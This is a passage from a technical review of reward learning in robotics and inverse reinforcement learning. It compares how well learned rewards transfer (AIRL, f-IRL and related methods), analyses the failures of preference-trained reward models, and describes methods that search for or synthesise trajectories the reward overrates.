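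The rank condition seems too weak to support that conclusion. In a ring of states where the only action moves the agent to the next state, the matrix has the required rank, but the expert never makes a choice, so its behaviour is consistent with every possible reward. If someone added a shortcut to the ring, the demonstrations would not show whether to take it. Decomposability correctly rules this case out, because no state in the ring leads to two others.

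### The moved wall and the disabled legs

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL in small random environments with 16 states and four actions. The state-only version recovered the true reward up to a constant, and a policy optimised for that reward after the transition probabilities changed was optimal. After the same change, the version that also used actions produced a policy only slightly better than random.

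In the second test, a point agent had to move through a small maze to a goal, passing a wall on the left during reward learning and on the right at test time. Only the state-only AIRL reward consistently produced new policies that reached the goal. Policies trained on rewards from GAN-GCL, an earlier adversarial method that classifies whole trajectories, had returns of −40.2 when the reward took actions as input and −41.8 when it did not. The policy that GAIL had learned in the original maze scored −29.9 when Fu and colleagues moved it to the new one without retraining. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arnob, 2020) reports returns of about −7.3 in both layouts for policies trained on the true reward.

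The third test changed the robot's body. Fu and colleagues learned a reward from demonstrations of the four-legged Ant running forwards, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. New policies trained on the state-only AIRL reward made the robot turn to face forwards and crawl on its hind legs, a gait absent from the demonstrations. Their average return over five runs was 130.3. GAN-GCL scored −44.8 and −43.4, and the transferred GAIL policy scored −58.8.

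The same algorithm scored 315.5 when trained on the true reward, so training on the learned reward achieved about 41 per cent of that score. This percentage may overstate the learned reward's performance, because 315.5 is probably far below the best score the disabled ant can reach. Arnob trained the ant on its true reward with soft actor-critic, the algorithm McKinney and colleagues used in HalfCheetah, and reports 1,089, though differences in software or scoring could explain part of the gap. The experiment is good evidence that the learned reward encourages moving forwards, but much weaker evidence that it equals the true reward.

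### Repeating the transfer tests

Arnob also repeated both transfer tests, using soft actor-critic to learn the reward and to retrain the policy. The agent solved the changed maze, with high variance over ten seeds, but the disabled ant did not learn to run. Soft actor-critic could train the disabled ant with the true reward, so the failure probably involves the learned reward. However, the test also differed from the original in that retraining started from the policy that had already learned the first task, and Arnob notes that such a policy explores little. Arnob also suspects that the leg sizes in the original test made the new gait easy to find, and leaves open whether the method could work with other bodies.

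Zhang and colleagues, in the paper with the three-state counterexample, separated the algorithm that learns the reward from the one that trains the new policy. They tried soft actor-critic and proximal policy optimization (PPO), which learns only from the current policy's own recent behaviour, in every combination of the two roles. They tested five transfers: three between mazes, one to the disabled ant and one to an ant with legs twice as long. Rewards learned with PPO and reused with soft actor-critic performed nearly as well as the true reward in all five. Rewards learned with soft actor-critic transferred poorly whichever algorithm trained the new policy.

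These results are the best support for AIRL's transfer claim, and they include a check relevant to the frozen-classifier problem. An adversarial reward keeps changing during training, so good transfer might depend on when training happened to stop. The team retrained policies on rewards taken from the end of training and from five random points late in training, and performance was consistently good.

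Their explanation is less convincing than their results. Soft actor-critic rewards randomness in the policy, and they prove that this adds an extra term to the learned reward. The term depends on the expert's action probabilities, and therefore on the original dynamics. But the proof assumes that the expert maximised only the reward. If the expert also valued randomness, as in the derivation by Fu and colleagues, the extra term cancels.

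### Retraining on the same body

Ni and colleagues designed f-IRL to end with a fixed reward that can train a policy from scratch. The method still uses a classifier, but only to measure how the policy's states differ from the expert's. In each round, reinforcement learning trains a policy on the current reward $r_\theta$, where θ stands for the network's weights. A discriminator then estimates the ratio between how often the expert and the policy visit each state. If it outputs 0.8 for a state, the estimated ratio is 0.8 / 0.2, or 4. The weights then move against the gradient

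$$\frac{1}{\alpha T}\,\mathrm{cov}\big(H(\tau),\ \nabla_\theta R_\theta(\tau)\big),$$

where the covariance is over the policy's trajectories τ of length T, and α sets how much the policy values randomness. $R_\theta(\tau)$ is the total learned reward of a trajectory, and $H(\tau)$ is the sum, over its states, of a decreasing function of the estimated ratio. In effect, each update raises the reward of trajectories through states that the expert visits more often than the policy does. When the two match, the updates stop and the reward keeps its shape, whereas a GAIL discriminator would flatten.

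Ni and colleagues trained new soft actor-critic policies to convergence on rewards learned from a single expert trajectory, keeping the body and dynamics the same. They compared f-IRL with AIRL and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning (MaxEnt IRL). The table gives true returns as a fraction of the expert's, with the f-IRL figures averaged over three versions of the method.

| Method | Policy | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
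|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-IRL | Sampler | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| f-IRL | Relearner | 0.93 | 0.88 | 1.02 | 0.82 |
| MaxEnt IRL | Sampler | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| MaxEnt IRL | Relearner | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| AIRL | Sampler | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| AIRL | Relearner | not tested | not tested | −0.03 | not tested |

The f-IRL and MaxEnt IRL relearners did about as well as their samplers or better. McKinney and colleagues, also using soft actor-critic on HalfCheetah, found relearning failures with rewards learned from preferences, so neither the body nor the algorithm is enough to cause such a failure. The AIRL sampler never learned to run, so the AIRL result is not a relearning failure in McKinney and colleagues' sense. Ni and colleagues learned the AIRL rewards with soft actor-critic, the choice that Zhang and colleagues later blamed for poor transfer.

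A weak sampler can also make a usable reward look poor, as the MaxEnt IRL results in Ant suggest. In a more extreme case from *Does Latent Context Help?*, a variant of AIRL called PEMIRL trained a policy that reached only 4.2 per cent of its goals, but new policies trained on PEMIRL's frozen reward reached 59.2 per cent.

Some newer methods have no sampler. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) recovers a reward only at the final stage, so any policy trained on it is a new one. Its rewards gave the best or nearly the best results in most maze and simulated kitchen tasks. For two harder manipulation tasks, the only test was whether the reward could distinguish good trajectories from bad ones. This is weaker evidence, because the frozen Atari rewards had also agreed with the true reward on a trained agent's behaviour.

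Ni and colleagues also used the disabled ant. Their f-IRL reward led to a return of 141.1, compared with 145.5 for MaxEnt IRL's reward, 130.3 for AIRL's and 315.5 for the true reward. They probably copied the AIRL and true-reward numbers from Fu and colleagues, who report identical ones. They also give GAIL a score of −29.9, which is its score in the maze, not with the ant. The small advantage of f-IRL over AIRL therefore seems to come from comparing separate studies that used different algorithms, and it is weak evidence of which reward is better.

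### Rewards that several experts share

A reward can also depend on the wrong features because of who gave the demonstrations. If most experts happen to take the same detour, a reward network trained on the pooled data may score the detour highly, even though it has nothing to do with the goal. In *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024) try to remove such features by keeping each expert's data separate.

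Their training loss adds a penalty for each expert, which measures whether multiplying the discriminator's output by a number slightly above or below 1 would fit that expert's data better. Relying on a feature that predicts all the experts' behaviour equally well adds no penalty, but relying on one that predicts one expert's behaviour strongly and another's weakly does, because the two experts' data call for different multipliers.

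The team learned rewards for five simulated robots from ten expert trajectories each, adding random noise to some of the experts' actions to make the demonstrations more varied. They then changed the robots' mass, joint range, motor range or surface friction and trained new policies from scratch for 1 million steps. The table shows average true returns over five seeds for one size of mass change. The smoothness penalty, a standard alternative, limits how sharply the network's output changes between similar inputs.

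| Frozen reward | Ant | Walker2d | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL, no penalty | 581 | −3 | 78 | 2,046 | 4,452 |
| AIRL, smoothness penalty | 1,194 | 3,388 | 3,383 | 4,389 | 1,789 |
| AIRL, invariance penalty | 1,880 | 4,163 | 3,335 | 4,478 | 5,108 |
| GAIL, no penalty | −746 | 328 | 1,638 | 886 | 123 |
| GAIL, invariance penalty | 230 | 1,173 | 2,637 | 2,366 | 550 |

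Across a range of mass changes, the invariance penalty improved AIRL's results in three of the five environments and did not worsen them in the other two. However, much of the improvement over plain AIRL can be explained without the causal account, because the smoothness penalty alone produces most or all of it in Walker2d, Hopper and HalfCheetah. Ovinnikov and colleagues also tuned the invariance penalty's strength for each environment based on how well the retrained policies performed. A user without the true reward could not do this, and they describe the need for tuning as the method's main limitation.

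The invariance penalty had no significant effect on the samplers during reward learning, and its benefit appeared only when Ovinnikov and colleagues trained new policies. They learned all their rewards with soft actor-critic, so the results also count against the idea that it always ruins an AIRL reward for transfer. These rewards may have transferred partly because the changes to the robots were milder than disabling two legs.

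### New seeds and new bodies

Retraining with a new random seed, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did, changes where the policy starts and what it explores. The environment stays the same, so a learned reward function can pass the test by leading the new policy back to the expert's actions. In theory, AIRL's unsplit $f$ would pass perfectly, although it contains only the expert's action probabilities. Moving a wall or removing a leg makes some of those actions useless, so to pass that test the function must reward reaching the goal or moving forwards in ways the expert never did.

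A policy's failure on the harder test is also more difficult to interpret. The learned reward may depend on the old dynamics, or it may be unable to train a new policy even in the original environment. Plain AIRL's return of 78 in Hopper, shown in the table above, could have either cause. Retraining with a new seed in the unchanged environment would distinguish them. Training on the true reward in the changed environment is just as necessary, because a robot with two disabled legs will score badly whatever reward it is trained on.

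A learned reward can train a new policy successfully and still be wrong. In the maze experiment, the wall moved but the goal did not, so a reward for standing at one fixed position would succeed. If the user had wanted the agent to follow the goal wherever it went, retraining with a new seed or moving the wall would not have exposed the mistake.

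## Experiments that vary one cause of failure at a time

Retraining can show that a learned reward is bad, but it is hard to tell from a policy's low score what went wrong. Some researchers have therefore kept the learning method fixed and changed one condition at a time, such as the inputs to the reward network or the share of wrong labels. *A Study of Causal Confusion in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) reports the broadest set of these experiments, and Tien and colleagues presented an expanded version at the ICLR conference in 2023.

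For each task, the team trained an expert policy on the true reward and recorded it while replacing 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent of its actions with random ones. An oracle then compared every pair of recordings by true return, with no sampler. The three datasets had 40 recordings (780 comparisons), 120 recordings (7,140 comparisons) and 324 recordings (52,326 comparisons). The team fitted a reward network to one of these datasets, froze the network, and trained a new policy on its reward for 1 million steps.

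The main results come from Reacher, the task with the jointed arm, and from two tasks in Assistive Gym, a simulator for care robots. In Feeding, a robot arm brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth without spilling, and in Itch Scratching it repeatedly scratches a spot on the patient's arm.

### High accuracy and bad behaviour

Tien and colleagues call a reward misidentified when it looks right on the data but leads reinforcement learning to the wrong behaviour. They test for this in two parts. The reward network must first predict the oracle's choices accurately on recordings it has never seen. Then the new policy and the expert must come out in opposite orders under the two rewards:

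$$\hat J(\pi_{\text{new}})>\hat J(\pi_{\text{expert}})\quad\text{while}\quad J(\pi_{\text{new}})<J(\pi_{\text{expert}}),$$

where $\hat J$ is the learned return and $J$ the true one. The reversal rules out failed reinforcement learning as the explanation, because even an algorithm that maximised the learned reward perfectly would have no reason to settle on the expert's behaviour.

All three tasks failed this test with the largest dataset. The table gives averages over three seeds and lists the new policy's figure before the expert's.

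| Task | Test accuracy | Learned return | True return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.966 | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 0.100 / 0.827 |
| Feeding | 0.976 | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 0.603 / 0.990 |
| Itch Scratching | 0.928 | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 0.013 / 0.970 |

The Reacher arm spun at high speed instead of stopping at the target. The feeding robot pushed the spoon past the patient's mouth and behind the head. In Itch Scratching, the robot moved its tool around the arm and almost never scratched the itch. The new policies also performed poorly in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, where their average true return was −747, compared with 179 for the expert.

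More comparisons did not reliably improve performance. From the smallest to the largest dataset, the success rate in Feeding rose from 0.057 to 0.603, but in Itch Scratching it stayed near zero. In Reacher, test accuracy rose from 0.939 to 0.966 while the true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7.

One reason may be that the data contain less information than the number of comparisons suggests. With error-free labels, all 52,326 comparisons follow from a single ranking of the 324 recordings, which carries as much information as about 2,240 yes-or-no answers.

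A network can also reach high accuracy on such data fairly easily. If the recordings divide evenly among the six noise levels, about five pairs in six come from different levels. If the true return also always fell as the noise rose, a network that detected only how random the actions were, and guessed between recordings at the same level, would be right on about 92 per cent of pairs. This estimate is rough because real returns overlap between levels, but an accuracy of 0.928 in Itch Scratching still does not show that the network responds to scratching.

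### Inputs that only correlate with the reward

The true reward in Reacher depends on the distance to the target and the torques. The reward network also received the joint angles, the target's coordinates and the speeds of the two joints, none of which affects the true reward directly. Tien and colleagues call these spurious features distractors. In the recordings, high joint speed was correlated with slightly higher reward, and the network learned a small positive weight for joint speed.

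A small weight in a learned reward can do great damage once a policy optimises that reward. Suppose the network adds 0.02 to the reward for each unit of joint speed. At a speed of 5, the bonus is 0.1 per step, which would rarely change the outcome of a comparison. At a speed of 100, it is 2 per step, and spinning earns more reward than reaching. The recordings contained no spinning that fast, so no label marked it as worse.

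Removing the distractors generally improved the policies, but not in Feeding, where the main error was in how the learned reward used a relevant input, the position of the spoon relative to the mouth. The reward kept increasing as the spoon moved in one direction, when it should have started decreasing once the spoon passed the mouth.

The first version of the study also tested a linear reward that used only a few hand-picked features taken from the true reward. After 2,000 comparisons, the resulting policies succeeded in 99.7 per cent of Feeding trials and 90.7 per cent of Itch Scratching trials. The policies did less well on Reacher, probably because the chosen features left out the torques. When the team added the raw observations to the hand-picked features, the results got worse, although the network had strictly more information. Comparisons can therefore be enough to learn these tasks,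 at least when someone who already knows the true reward selects the inputs.

In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) controlled the correlation directly. They simulated a robot arm at a table with a red cube and a blue cube, and used synthetic labels that always favoured handling the larger cube. During training, the larger cube had the same colour throughout each task, so colour predicted the labels as well as size did. The researchers then swapped the colours. On the picking task, the accuracy of an ordinary preference-trained reward fell from 0.980 to 0.540, close to guessing. When the input was camera images instead of numerical states, accuracy fell from 0.833 to 0.167, so the learned reward was usually higher for handling the smaller cube.

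The experimenters changed the scene themselves, so no policy had to search for an exploit. The result therefore isolates one step in the explanation of the Reacher failure by showing that a reward network can depend on an irrelevant input and still be accurate on familiar data. However, the correlation in this experiment was perfect, so the network could fit the labels equally well without using size. In Reacher, the correlation with joint speed was slight, and the error became serious only because the policy pushed the speed so high.

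Hwang and colleagues try to supply the missing information by having the labeller give a reason, such as "the cube is larger". Their method, ReCouPLe, turns each clip into a vector φ and each reason into a vector ψ, and splits the clip's vector into a part that points along the reason and a remainder:

$$\phi_{\parallel}=\frac{\phi^{\top}\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^{2}}\,\psi,\qquad \phi_{\perp}=\phi-\phi_{\parallel}.$$

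Each part contributes a share of the reward, and training fits the preferences with the share from $\phi_{\parallel}$ alone. The stricter of two versions also penalises any difference between the two clips in the share from $\phi_{\perp}$, so a feature unrelated to the reason should not be able to determine the outcome of the comparison.

With two tasks in the training data, the stricter version raised colour-swapped accuracy on picking to 0.820. Some of this improvement came from the second task, in which the larger cube was blue instead of red, since an ordinary reward trained on both tasks without reasons reached 0.600. With four tasks the gap was smaller, at 0.773 with reasons and 0.707 without, and the ordinary reward did slightly better on the pulling task. The advantage was larger with camera images, where four-task accuracy on picking was 0.960 with reasons and 0.533 without.

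The method still reached an accuracy of 0.783 on picking when only a quarter of the comparisons came with a reason. But the synthetic labeller always named the correct feature, while people often cannot say exactly why they prefer something. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that reasons from people may be noisy or costly to collect.

### Larger networks and wrong labels

A reward network that is too small might be unable to represent the true reward, so Tien and colleagues also tried larger ones. Performance improved steadily with network size only in Feeding with the largest dataset. In Reacher with the largest dataset, a moderate increase in size helped, but a further increase produced worse policies than the smallest network did. With the smallest dataset, larger networks tended to do worse, as one would expect when models with more parameters are trained on little data.

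To study noise, the team replaced the oracle with the kinds of faulty teachers Lee and colleagues defined, testing one fault at a time. These teachers included a stochastic one, which errs at the rate given by the Bradley-Terry model, and one that skips pairs of poor recordings.

Noise made the policies much worse while test accuracy stayed high. Rewards learned from the stochastic teacher and the teacher that skips pairs were at least as accurate as those learned from the oracle, but they trained far worse policies. Some reward models with a validation accuracy of 0.995 gave worse results than models trained on less data that reached 0.985, so choosing between them by accuracy would have selected the worse one.

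The stochastic teacher did this damage while mislabelling only 2.7 per cent of pairs in the middle dataset and 2.9 per cent in the largest. It made few errors because whole recordings usually differ widely in return. When two returns differ by 5, for instance, it errs less than 1 per cent of the time. The error rate hardly changed with dataset size, yet adding more noisy comparisons seemed to make the policies worse.

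Skalse and colleagues proved that such errors can be informative, but their proof assumes unlimited data. With a few hundred recordings, the network apparently fitted some of the errors instead of learning from how often they occurred.

Larger networks and noisy labels each reduced the EPIC distance between the learned and true rewards on the training data, but increased it on the states that the new policies visited.

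### Missing inputs and complicated motions

Leaving out an important input caused one of the clearest failures. Tien and colleagues removed information about the food from the Feeding reward network's inputs, so it could detect the spoon's position but not whether food had fallen off. The success rate was 0.973 with the full inputs and 0.040 without the food information. The robot still brought the spoon close to the mouth, but spilled the food on the way.

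As a control, a policy that also could not observe the food but received the true reward succeeded in 99 per cent of trials. A policy can therefore feed well without observing where the food is, as long as the reward reflects the food's position. Because the learned reward lacked that information, it put too much weight on the distance to the mouth and on joint angles and actions that had merely coincided with success.

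Results also varied widely between experiments. The fully informed reward reached a success rate of 0.973 in this experiment, while the success rate for Feeding in the main experiment was 0.603, and the researchers do not explain the difference. The gap between 0.973 and 0.040 is probably too large to be due to chance, but smaller differences between conditions in this study call for caution.

Reward learning failed on the Itch Scratching task even when the network had every input it needed. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the target, the contact point has moved far enough since the previous contact, and the force stays under a limit. Training with more data, a larger network, no distractors, perfect labels and information about the previous step still did not produce a policy that scratched the itch.

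Performance improved sharply when Tien and colleagues added a single input indicating whether the robot had just scratched successfully. This suggests that the network could use this information but could not derive it from positions and forces. They suspect that simple correlations interfere with learning, because a few variables that correlate with success throughout a recording are easier to learn than a rule in which each variable matters only in combination with others. Adding such an input has limited value outside simulation, because a programmer who can write a reliable scratch detector has already written much of the reward.

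### Measuring distribution shift

The explanations for Reacher and Feeding share a step: the new policy reaches states where the labels do not constrain the network. Tien and colleagues measured this shift with the symmetric Kullback-Leibler divergence,

$$D=\mathbb{E}_{p}\left[\log\frac{p(s,a)}{q(s,a)}\right]+\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log\frac{q(s,a)}{p(s,a)}\right],$$

where $p$ is how often a step appears in the reward's training data and $q$ is how often the new policy takes it. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match. If the new policy's steps are typically ten times as common in its own behaviour as in the data, the second term is log 10, or about 2.3.

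The team estimated the ratios with a classifier, as f-IRL does, because it is impossible to count how often each step occurs in a continuous space. They trained the classifier to distinguish 50 trajectories in the training data from 50 generated by the new policy, then converted its outputs into estimates of log(p/q). The table compares the divergence with and without each suspected cause of failure.

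| Task | Suspected cause | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding | Food inputs hidden | 4.7 | 45.7 |
| Itch Scratching | No scratch indicator | 8.6 | 15.6 |
| Itch Scratching | Distractors | 8.6 | 18.7 |
| Feeding | Distractors | 7.0 | 4.7 |
| Feeding, with distractors | Stochastic labels | 4.7 | 13.2 |
| Feeding, without distractors | Stochastic labels | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| Reacher, middle dataset | Stochastic labels | 6.8 | 8.9 |
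| Reacher, largest dataset | Stochastic labels | 7.4 | 6.7 |

The divergence rose in six of the eight comparisons. One exception, the distractors in Feeding, fits the earlier finding that removing them did not improve the policies. The pattern supports the explanation, but the exact figures mean little when the divergence is large, because the estimates of a classifier that can separate the two sets almost perfectly depend heavily on how long and how strictly it was trained. The value of 45.7 is therefore best read as showing that the two sets hardly overlap.

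To test whether leaving the training data causes the failures, the team penalized policies for leaving it. They subtracted the classifier's estimate of the divergence, multiplied by a constant λ, from the learned reward. None of the values they tried for λ (0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10) helped. The policies exploited the combined reward too and performed even worse than without the penalty.

The design of the penalty probably explains much of this. Tien and colleagues trained the classifier before reinforcement learning and then kept it fixed. It had learned to separate the training data from the behaviour of one earlier policy, such as spinning an arm. For behaviour absent from both sets, its output was as unconstrained as the learned reward's, so the new policy had two networks to exploit instead of one. Updating the classifier as the policy changed, as adversarial imitation methods do, would be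 a fairer test. The team expects that other ways of penalising the shift could work.

### Labelling new behaviour and choosing comparisons

The other obvious response is to label what the new policy does. Christiano and colleagues and Ibarz and colleagues both recommended continued labelling, so Tien and colleagues ran a preliminary test of it. Starting from a reward and policy trained on the fixed dataset, they recorded ten trajectories of the latest policy. The oracle compared these with one another and with all the earlier trajectories. The team then trained the existing reward network for 10 more passes through the enlarged dataset and the existing policy for 100 more iterations, and repeated the process 50 times. The policies still performed poorly, even though test error stayed very low.

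This result is surprising because the comparisons between new and old behaviour should have exposed the behaviour that the reward overrated. The reason may be that the loop carried its errors forward. Both the policy and the reward network continued training from their existing weights, so a policy that had learned to spin in the first stage had to unlearn it. The more successful repair loop of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues restarted the policy and the correction network in every round, and it began with a hand-written reward that was partly right. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which difference matters, but together they suggest that fresh labels alone are not enough.

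Tien and colleagues labelled all the new pairs rather than selecting the most informative ones. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, kept the recordings fixed and chose which of them to compare. They worked in small gridworlds, so their results bear on the learning problem more than on robots. In three of their six tasks, the agent walks to a goal while holding a glass of water. The water ripples while the agent moves, then settles when it stops. In recordings where the agent walks straight to the goal and stays there, still water predicts success, but a policy rewarded for still water can earn that reward by standing anywhere. In the other three tasks, the goal's position or colour is usually the same during training but varies at test time.

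IMPEC builds a ranked chain of recordings. It uses a reward network whose weights are probability distributions, and repeatedly selects the recording whose rank would most reduce the uncertainty in those weights. The labeller compares this recording with others in the chain until its place is clear. Placing a recording among 29 others takes about five answers, which together imply how it compares with all 29, and the method adds these 29 comparisons to the training data. The network's predictions shorten the search further.

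The table gives average true returns over five seeds, with standard deviations. Ordinary preference learning and IMPEC could each ask the labeller 600 questions in Lava-Position and Go to Door, and 300 in the other tasks. The p-values are for the hypothesis that IMPEC does better.

| Task | Ordinary method | IMPEC | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 12.9 ± 8.2 | 18.1 ± 2.2 | 0.10 |
| Dynamic Obstacles | 7.2 ± 6.6 | 11.8 ± 2.8 | 0.09 |
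| Lava | 8.7 ± 12.8 | 17.7 ± 2.0 | 0.08 |
| Lava-Position | 3.5 ± 1.3 | 7.2 ± 2.2 | 0.01 |
| Fetch | 10.6 ± 2.9 | 11.5 ± 1.2 | 0.26 |
| Go to Door | 1.6 ± 0.3 | 1.7 ± 0.5 | 0.37 |

The ordinary method has large standard deviations because it learns the right goal with some seeds and the spurious one with others. In a larger comparison with 25 seeds, IMPEC failed twice and the ordinary method six times (p = 0.082). Chen and colleagues describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong, and only Lava-Position shows a clear difference. Selecting pairs by expected information without building a chain also failed six times, so the ranking seems to matter more than the selection.

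They also gave the ordinary method more data. It still failed on some seeds with 900 comparisons, and its results became as consistent as IMPEC's only with 1,500. They count this as ten times IMPEC's data, but IMPEC needs another 150 answers to build the chain, on top of the 150 labelled pairs it starts with. The ordinary method therefore needs about five times as many answers from a person.

The chain also makes the method vulnerable to wrong answers, because one mistake can put a recording in the wrong place and lead to many false comparisons. Chen and colleagues, who kept the noise low, name this sensitivity as a possible weakness. It could be serious, given that error rates below 3 per cent did so much damage in the robot tasks.

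### The HalfCheetah exception

In HalfCheetah, unlike the other robot tasks, Tien and colleagues found a misidentified reward only with the smallest dataset. The new policy's figure again comes before the expert's.

| Comparisons | Validation accuracy | Learned return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 780 | 0.971 | 1,608 / 1,101 | 1,627 / 3,447 |
| 7,140 | 0.993 | 684 / 676 | 2,968 / 3,447 |
| 52,326 | 0.997 | 191 / 816 | 1,237 / 3,447 |

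With the most data, the learned reward correctly ranked the expert far above the new policy, but the new policy still ran badly. Tien and colleagues blame reinforcement learning and expect that this reward would give good results with better settings and longer training. They attribute the learned reward's quality to the simple task, in which the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, one of the network's inputs.

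The figures rule out exploitation only by this particular policy. A reversed ranking of two policies can show that a reward is wrong, but a correct ranking doesn't show that it is right, because a stronger algorithm might find behaviour that scores above 816 on the learned reward and runs no better. Longer training can also make things worse, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found in the glucose simulation.

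It is also unclear whether reinforcement learning was at fault, because the expert had learned to run by training on the true reward. If the expert used the same algorithm and settings, the learned reward must have been harder to learn from, which in practice means it gave too little guidance. A simpler possible explanation is that the two rewards differed in scale. Reinforcement learning settings that work at one scale can fail at another, even when the rewards are equivalent. McKinney and colleagues normalised their learned rewards for this reason, so scale is a less likely explanation for their relearning failures.

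McKinney and colleagues suspect that the failure came from a shortage of clips showing behavior between flailing and good running. The recordings used by Tien and colleagues ranged from entirely random actions to the undisturbed expert, but even the largest dataset did not produce a good policy, so a wide range of true returns is not enough.

Both findings could be right. An expert whose actions are 60 per cent random may earn the same return as a half-trained policy but move quite differently. Data from noisy experts could therefore cover every level of reward and still miss the clumsy gaits of a policy that is learning to run. In Reacher, Tien and colleagues found that recordings from successive stages of an expert's training worked no better than their noisy recordings. That is only weak evidence against this explanation, because Reacher, unlike HalfCheetah, does not require a coordinated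 gait.

The missing learned returns of McKinney and colleagues' samplers and relearners would show whether their failures resemble the result with 780 comparisons or the one with 52,326. Continuing to train a copy of the skilled sampler on the frozen reward could separate poor guidance from exploitation more directly. If the copy keeps running well, the reward is adequate near good behaviour, and the difficulty is in reaching that behaviour. If its learned return climbs while its running deteriorates, it is exploiting the reward, and better reinforcement learning would make the failure worse.

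## Searching directly for states and trajectories the reward overrates

Training a new policy to look for mistakes in a learned reward is slow, and it finds only the mistakes that one reinforcement learning algorithm happens to reach. A reward model is a neural network, so a researcher can calculate how a small change in any input would affect its output. A program can then search for overrated behaviour without training a policy, by repeatedly changing the inputs in the direction that raises the output.

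### The search as an optimisation problem

The smallest search starts from a recorded state $s$ and looks for the change δ that raises the learned reward most:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\ \hat r(s+\delta).$$

Here $\lVert\delta\rVert$ is the size of the change and ε is the largest size allowed. Researchers in image recognition use the same kind of search to find adversarial examples, which are images changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier give the wrong label. A larger search varies a whole trajectory to maximise the sum of the learned rewards along it.

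A high-scoring result is useful only if it is bad under the true reward, because otherwise the search has found good behaviour. It may also have to stay close to a real state, since the network's output for a meaningless set of numbers may not matter. It may have to be reachable, meaning that some sequence of actions would bring the robot there under the simulator's physics. Meeting one of these constraints does not guarantee meeting the others.

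Suppose a robot should stand on a target, and its true reward is −d, where d is its distance from the target. The learned reward is −d + 0.05ω, where ω is how fast the robot spins. Robots in the training data spin at about 2, which adds only 0.1, so the learned reward looks right on these data, as it did for the Reacher arm. Spinning at 200 adds 10, so a robot doing this 5 units from the target scores 5, while one standing still on the target scores 0.

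A search confined to small changes misses this error. When the robot starts at a distance of 5 with a spin of 2, and ε is 0.5, the best change moves it about 0.5 closer and raises its spin by only 0.025, so nearly all of the gain is real progress. The result depends on the units. If the network receives spin in units of 100, the same search raises the spin by about 49 and exposes the problem.

Whether the error matters depends on the robot's physical limits. Suppose a fast-spinning robot cannot get closer than 5 units to the target. If its motors can reach a spin of 200, spinning scores 5, while standing still on the target scores 0. If they can only reach 50, spinning scores at most −2.5, so a policy does better by staying on the target, even though the formula is just as wrong. If the robot could spin at 200 while on the target, it would earn the highest learned reward and still do what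 the user wanted.

### Inventing trajectories for a user to label

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) built a search of this kind into reward learning. Its method, ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization), synthesizes trajectories, has a user label them, and refits the reward model before any agent acts on it.

ReQueST first trains a generative model of the environment on recordings of random policies acting without a user. The model estimates how likely each starting state is and how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. Multiplying these probabilities gives $p_\phi(\tau)$, the likelihood of a whole trajectory, where φ denotes the model's weights. When the states are images, another network compresses each one from more than 12,000 pixel values to 32 numbers, and the search varies those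 numbers instead.

The reward model is an ensemble of four classifiers that estimate the probability that a step is good, unsafe or neutral. Each class has a fixed reward, such as 1 for good, −10 for unsafe and 0 for neutral, and the model averages these rewards, weighted by the estimated probabilities. So a step with an estimated 90 per cent chance of being good and 10 per cent chance of being unsafe receives 0.9 − 1, or −0.1.

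In each round, ReQueST creates one trajectory for each of four objectives:

- **Uncertainty:** find steps on which the classifiers disagree, measured by the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between each classifier's prediction and the ensemble's average.
- **High reward:** find the highest predicted reward, so that the user can correct behaviour the model overrates.
- **Low reward:** find the lowest predicted reward, which adds examples of unsafe behaviour that ordinary data may lack.
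- **Novelty:** find states far from those the user has already labelled.

If $J(\tau)$ is the score of a trajectory on one of these objectives, the search solves

$$\max_\tau\ J(\tau)+\lambda\log p_\phi(\tau).$$

The constant λ is the realism weight. A trajectory that is ten times as likely as another gets an advantage of about 2.3λ. At λ = 0, the search ignores likelihood and may produce impossible movements. Reddy and colleagues write λ = ∞ for a version that chooses only the starting state and the actions, and uses the learned dynamics to generate the later states.

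The user labels every step of the four trajectories, the classifiers train again on all the labels so far, and the process repeats until the user is satisfied. The formula doesn't include the true reward, because the method is meant for tasks where nobody can write it down. The user therefore has to recognise which high-scoring trajectories are bad.

Afterwards, an agent uses the finished reward model for planning. At each step, it predicts the results of different action sequences and takes the first action of the sequence with the highest total learned reward. Like a relearner, this agent optimises a reward that no longer changes, but it can exploit only what it can predict within its planning horizon.

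### The hidden trap

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on a navigation task in which an agent must reach a goal region in a square while avoiding a trap. During reward learning, the agent starts in the lower left corner, far from the trap. In the test, it starts in the upper right corner, near the trap, and has to go around the trap.

One experiment compared ReQueST with two methods that could collect labels only on an agent's behaviour in the training environment. In one, the agent planned to maximise the current learned reward, and in the other it moved at random. ReQueST's reward model correctly classified every unsafe state in the evaluation data, and its agent never entered the trap. The other reward models correctly classified none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed in 75 per cent of runs.

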